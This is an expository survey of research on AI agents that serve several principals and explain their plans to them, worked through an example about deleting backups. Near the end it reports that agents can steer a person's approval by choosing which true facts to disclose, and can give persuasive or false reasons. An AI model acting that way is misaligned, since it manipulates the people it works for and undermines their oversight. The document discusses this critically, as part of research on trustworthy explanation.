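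Designers can reduce the number of permission requests by limiting what an agent can damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without asking, cut permission requests by 84%. This protection fails if someone sets the sandbox's boundary wrongly. Agents could also ask only about risky actions, but the paper found no product that did this. A and B can at least send Dana one joint question instead of one each.

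### Several principals with no common authority

A and B both work for Dana, so her answer settles what they should do. But suppose backup 2 also holds data from a partner company, whose manager, Omar, has his own agent. If Dana wants the backup deleted and Omar wants it kept, asking either of them again won't help, because neither has authority over the other.

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol for such cases. They argue that a resolution has to come from agreement between the principals, a policy they accepted in advance, or an arbiter they both recognise. In the protocol's stricter mode, the agents work as follows:

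1. Each agent announces what it plans to do and which resources that will affect.
2. A coordinating program looks for overlaps and reports any conflict.
3. The agents involved accept or dispute the report and can explain their positions.
4. If they can't agree, they pass the conflict to the arbiter.
5. If nobody resolves it in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed resource.

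In a demonstration, three agents planned a family holiday. The father's agent reserved the second and third days for camping, while the mother's agent proposed a small hotel for the second. The coordinator reported the overlap, and the agents settled on the hotel for the second day and camping for the third.

Announcing plans in advance would help with backup 2, because Omar's agent could object before anyone deleted it. But the current coordinator finds conflicts by comparing lists of resources, so it would detect that both agents planned to change backup 2 but not that they understood "old" differently. The protocol also relies on all the principals trusting the coordinator. Qian and colleagues report that the protocol made a code review 4.8 times faster, but they ran the comparison once, against a process in which the agents had to take turns.

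If deleting the backup requires both principals' consent, the agents should first ask whoever is more likely to refuse, assuming both are equally easy to ask. Suppose Dana would agree with probability 0.98 and Omar with probability 0.5. Asking Dana first takes 1.98 questions on average, because the agents will nearly always have to ask Omar as well. Asking Omar first takes 1.5, because half the time he will refuse and they won't need to ask Dana.

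Blocking changes to backup 2 while the principals disagree protects Omar's data, but it leaves the disk 100 GB short for Dana's migration. The two companies should agree beforehand on what happens if the principals haven't decided by Friday. For example, they could let the agents move the backup to storage both companies can reach.

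## Showing the principal the plan and correcting misunderstandings

Suppose A and B decide to move backup 2 to rented storage. Both accept the plan because it frees enough space and keeps the backup whatever "old" means. They show it to Dana before they start, and she wonders why they want to pay to move a backup that isn't in the way. The agents tested the plan only against their own combined beliefs, and Dana believes something different about the migration.

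*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a plan can be the best one in a robot's own model and still make no sense to a person who understands that model differently. The agents can change the plan to fit what the person expects, or they can correct the person's understanding. The plan Dana expects would leave the disk 100 GB short on Friday, so A and B have to explain what Dana has misunderstood.

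### Correcting the principal's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's planning model. Let Mᴿ be the agents' model and Mᴴ the person's version of it. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The agents' plan needs explaining when

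C(π, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ) but C(π, Mᴴ) > C\*(Mᴴ).

Suppose Dana wants to keep backup 2, and her model differs from the agents' in four ways:

- The migration needs 300 GB, but she thinks it needs 200 GB.
- Renting storage costs 5, but she thinks it costs 1.
- An office server has 150 GB free, which would cost nothing to use. She doesn't know this.
- Technicians will wipe that server on Friday night. She doesn't know this either.

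In Dana's model, deleting backup 1 has already freed enough space, so the best plan is to stop there at no further cost. In the agents' model, stopping there fails, and renting storage is the cheapest plan that works.

A complete explanation corrects Dana's model enough that the agents' plan is the best one in her model as well as in theirs. Every correction must match the agents' model, so they can't invent a reason. Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation, two of which can be incomplete or long.

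| Explanation | What Dana learns | Does the plan look best to her? | Does it still look best if she hears about the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch: differences about the plan's own actions | The price | No | No |
| Minimally complete: the fewest corrections that make the plan best | The 300 GB | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic: the fewest that keep it best whatever she learns later | The 300 GB and the wiping of the server | Yes | Yes |
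| Model patch: every difference | All four facts | Yes | Yes |

The plan patch makes the plan look worse to Dana, because she learns only that a move she already thought was pointless is also expensive. The minimally complete explanation works until a colleague mentions the free server, which makes paying for storage look wasteful to her again.

Chakraborti and colleagues show the same weakness with a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. If a person learns only that driving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan makes sense to them. If they later learn that the robot must also crouch, but not that tucking the arm makes it do so, they will expect a separate crouching step and think the plan is missing one.

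To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts from the person's model and tries larger and larger sets of corrections, working out the best plan after each. To find a monotonic one, it starts from the agents' model and looks for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. In test problems about stacking blocks and driving planetary rovers, where the two models differed in ten ways, one to three corrections made a complete explanation. In delivery problems with five differences, the program needed four or five corrections. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

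The method assumes that the agents know what the person believes and that the person can plan as well as they can. It also treats all corrections as equally useful, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

People don't naturally keep their explanations this short. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that followed the 2017 paper. In it, 22 people played a search-and-rescue robot and explained its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of those who could correct as much as they liked marked every difference between the maps, while most of those told to use as little information as possible gave minimally complete explanations. Both groups were more confident that their corrections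 were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words.

### When the principal's model corrects the agents

Dana may be surprised by the plan because the agents are wrong. She may know that the vendor cut the migration to 200 GB on Wednesday, in which case nobody needs to move backup 2. Chakraborti and colleagues let the person negotiate a change to the robot's model in such cases, but their algorithms only compute corrections to the person's model.

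A principal who is wrong about the facts can still reveal what she wants by describing the plan she had in mind. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for a cup of tea and describes a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, climbs it and takes down the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders. It could use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the plan suggests that the person wants good tea.

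The true goal G\* includes the stated goal G and perhaps some unstated conditions. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the person's plan would achieve all of G\* if the person's model were right. The robot therefore works as follows:

1. It simulates the person's plan in the person's model and lists every fact that would hold at the end.
2. If it can make all those facts true by some plan of its own, it does so without asking anything.
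3. Otherwise, it asks about one unstated fact at a time, such as whether the tea must be made with good leaves.
4. It drops the facts the person doesn't care about, and acts once it can achieve everything that remains on the list.
5. If it can't achieve something the person does care about, it reports that there is no acceptable plan.

To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the goal:

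P(f ∈ G\*) ∝ exp(−β |C(πᴴ) − C(π_f)|).

Here πᴴ is the person's plan, π_f is the optimal plan in the person's model that achieves both G and f, and β measures how carefully the person plans. A fact scores highly if it explains why the person's plan was longer than the stated goal required. For example, wanting good leaves explains why the plan included the ladder. The robot also considers whether it could achieve the fact, because learning that the person wants something impossible settles the matter at once.

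Suppose Dana tells A and B, "I thought you'd just delete last year's backup." In her model, that plan leaves enough space for the migration and keeps backup 2 intact on the disk. The agents can't achieve all of this, so they ask whether backup 2 has to stay on this disk. If she says no, they can move it without asking anything else.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 benchmark problems, each with one part of the goal missing from the instruction. In 13 of them, the agent asked nothing because it could achieve everything the simulated user expected. The algorithm helped much less in the block-stacking problems, including one where the agent asked about an average of 7.3 out of 8 facts. Achieving every expected fact can also be wasteful, since the agent might do extra work for a condition the user never cared about.

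### Rewards that are right only in the principal's model

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies the same idea to reward functions. It defines an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never" or "at least sometimes". The user picks a reward that would produce the expected behaviour in the user's own model. The reward is misspecified if the agent's model has an optimal policy for it that breaks an expectation.

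They prove that sometimes no reward can satisfy both the user and the task. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user believes the reverse. Any reward that looks right to the user therefore makes the agent press the wrong switch. They conclude that methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one true reward that fits both models, can't work in every case.

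The example depends on rewarding the choice of switch. A reward for being in the safe state would be right in both models, because the agent would work out which switch to press. This is a good reason to ask principals to specify outcomes instead of actions. "Make 300 GB free and keep everything less than a year old" would have remained correct despite more of Dana's mistakes than "delete the old backups".

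The 2024 algorithm infers what the user might have wanted from the policies that are optimal for the stated reward in the user's model. States that none of these policies visit may be forbidden, and states that all of them visit may be required, because the user would have chosen a different reward if an optimal policy could enter a forbidden state or skip a required one. The agent then looks for a policy in its own model that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possibly required ones. If there is none, it finds the policy that violates these constraints least and asks the user about the states involved.

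For A and B, the list of states that may be forbidden would include rented storage. Dana never expected the agents to need it, so her instruction isn't evidence that she would let an outside company hold the data. The agents should ask her even if they are sure what "old" means.

In tests on five kinds of grid world, with grids of up to 144 squares, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but it couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mostly shows the value of asking. The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows the user's model and that the user answers correctly.

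### Letting the principal challenge the plan

An agent that doesn't know what the principal believes can let her raise objections. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user's question adds a constraint to the planning problem. If Dana asks, "Why not leave backup 2 where it is?", the agents can plan again with that constraint and show her that the disk would be 100 GB short.

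*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) gives users four critical questions to ask, and the planner answers each with a different type of argument.

| The user asks whether it is possible | The planner shows |
|---|---|
| for the plan to be a solution | that the actions lead from the starting state to the goals |
| to perform this action | that its preconditions hold |
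| to reach this state | which action produces it, and from which earlier state |
| to achieve this goal | which action makes it true |

Each question attacks an argument in Dung's sense, and the planner's answer attacks the question. Mahesar and Parsons prove that the argument for a plan belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the plan is valid. The dialogue always ends, because the user can't ask the same question about the same part of the plan twice. If the planner can't answer a question, the plan is invalid. Their earlier version, *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020), also covers simultaneous actions.

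These proofs assume that the user accepts only facts in the planner's model, which rules out the kind of disagreement Dana has with A and B. If the 300 GB figure is out of date, the planner's answers will all be correct according to its model, but the model will be wrong. Dana also can't ask whether there is a cheaper plan. If she stops asking questions because she has a meeting, the system records the explanation as acceptable.

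*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) lets the user bring in other evidence. The user can query a claim, and the agent can support it. Either side can refute the other's arguments or say that it understands. Dana might ask why the agents want to move backup 2, and they would reply that the migration needs 300 GB. She could refute this with an email that gives 200 GB, and they could answer that the vendor added a photo archive after sending it. If she has no more objections or questions, she says that she understands, which doesn't commit her to agreeing.

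Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends and succeeds. Success here means only that the agent's decision follows if the user adds the agent's arguments to their picture of what the agent knows and drops whatever conflicts with them. The proof assumes that the user takes in the arguments. In the largest simulations, the dialogues averaged up to 556 moves, far more than Dana would have the patience for.

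Vasileiou and colleagues also ran a study in which 97 people had to find out why a household robot was offline. One group got a single explanation, while the other could choose from four follow-up questions.

| | Participants | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
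| Asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference in comprehension is large, but the dialogue isn't necessarily the cause. Each test question had four possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 1.0 on average. The group that got a single explanation scored much lower, which suggests they lacked the facts they needed and picked wrong answers that the story made plausible. A longer explanation with the same facts as the dialogue might have closed much of the gap. People also chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may have been more interested to begin with.

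### Showing where the agents could have chosen differently

A principal can only challenge an assumption she notices. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps and finds that the price matches the website. At the entrance, the class has to pay more because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The steps the teacher checked didn't show that there was another price.

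An agentic path map shows the choices an agent made, the alternatives, and where each would have led. A and B could show Dana this one:

| What the agents assumed | Alternative | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| "Old" means past one year | "Old" means over 30 days | They would delete backup 2 and save 5 |
| The migration needs 300 GB | It needs 200 GB | They would leave backup 2 where it is |
| An outside company may hold the data | It may not | They would have no plan yet and would need Dana's help |

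Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested such displays on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each person gave an estimate, saw the results of a data analysis and then gave a new estimate. In one task they saw a single analysis, chosen because its result was the highest or lowest of nine reasonable ones. In the other they saw three or all nine. The study measured how far people moved towards the extreme result:

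weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

When people saw several analyses, the weight was about 0.28 lower and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent over two minutes longer on the display and found the task more mentally demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little. When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific alternative to the agent's choices, which suggests that Dana might not think of the alternatives by herself.

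The single result was deliberately extreme, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a typical result. Human experts also wrote the list of reasonable analyses. An agent would have to write its own, and it might leave out the most important assumption because it never noticed making it. The displays are designed for people to review after an agent has finished. That is fine for a price estimate, but A and B should show Dana the map before they delete anything.

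### What approval proves

Dana could approve the plan because it does what she wants, or because the explanation sounded convincing. Suppose 70% of the plans she sees are right for her. The table shows how different explanations could change the chance that a plan she approves is right for her.

| | Right plans she approves | Wrong plans she approves | All plans she approves | Chance that an approved plan is right |
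|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 20% | 62% | 90% |
| A persuasive explanation | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 79% |
| An informative explanation | 95% | 5% | 68% | 98% |

The persuasive explanation gets the most approvals, but each approval is weaker evidence that the plan is what the user wants. A designer who judged explanations by how often users approved would still choose the persuasive one.

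*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people and agents, warns that a fluent explanation may make people more likely to accept a recommendation without giving the real basis for it. Language models can leave out factors that influenced their answers, and explanations don't consistently help people and AI systems make better decisions together. In the study of the offline robot, people who got a single explanation answered almost every question wrongly but still rated their satisfaction close to the middle of the scale, so satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they had understood.

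Agents can also mislead people with true statements. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which facts to disclose. This is a particular risk with minimal explanations, because the agents choose the facts that make their plan look best. Neither the minimally complete nor the minimally monotonic explanation would tell Dana that storage costs 5 instead of 1, because moving the backup is the best plan at either price. But both models take Friday's deadline as fixed, and if Dana knew the real price, she might prefer to postpone the migration. Chakraborti and colleagues add that if explanations no longer had to match the agents' own model, the agents could give reasons they knew to be false.

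Mirsky and colleagues recommend explanations that people can contest, with links to the evidence and a way to see how correcting a premise changes the conclusion. They would judge success by whether people delegate, check and intervene at the right times. Even in their shortest explanation to Dana, the agents could include the price and anything they can't undo. They could also check her understanding by asking where she expects backup 2 to be on Monday, since the answer "on the disk" would mean she had approved a different plan.

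Even if Dana's approval is informed, it covers only what the agents showed her. She could approve moving backup 2 because she wants to keep it, or because 5 is a small loss and she doesn't care what happens to the backup. Her approval lets A and B go ahead, but they shouldn't treat it as proof that "old" means past one year. To find out, they would have to offer her a choice between deleting the backup and moving it.
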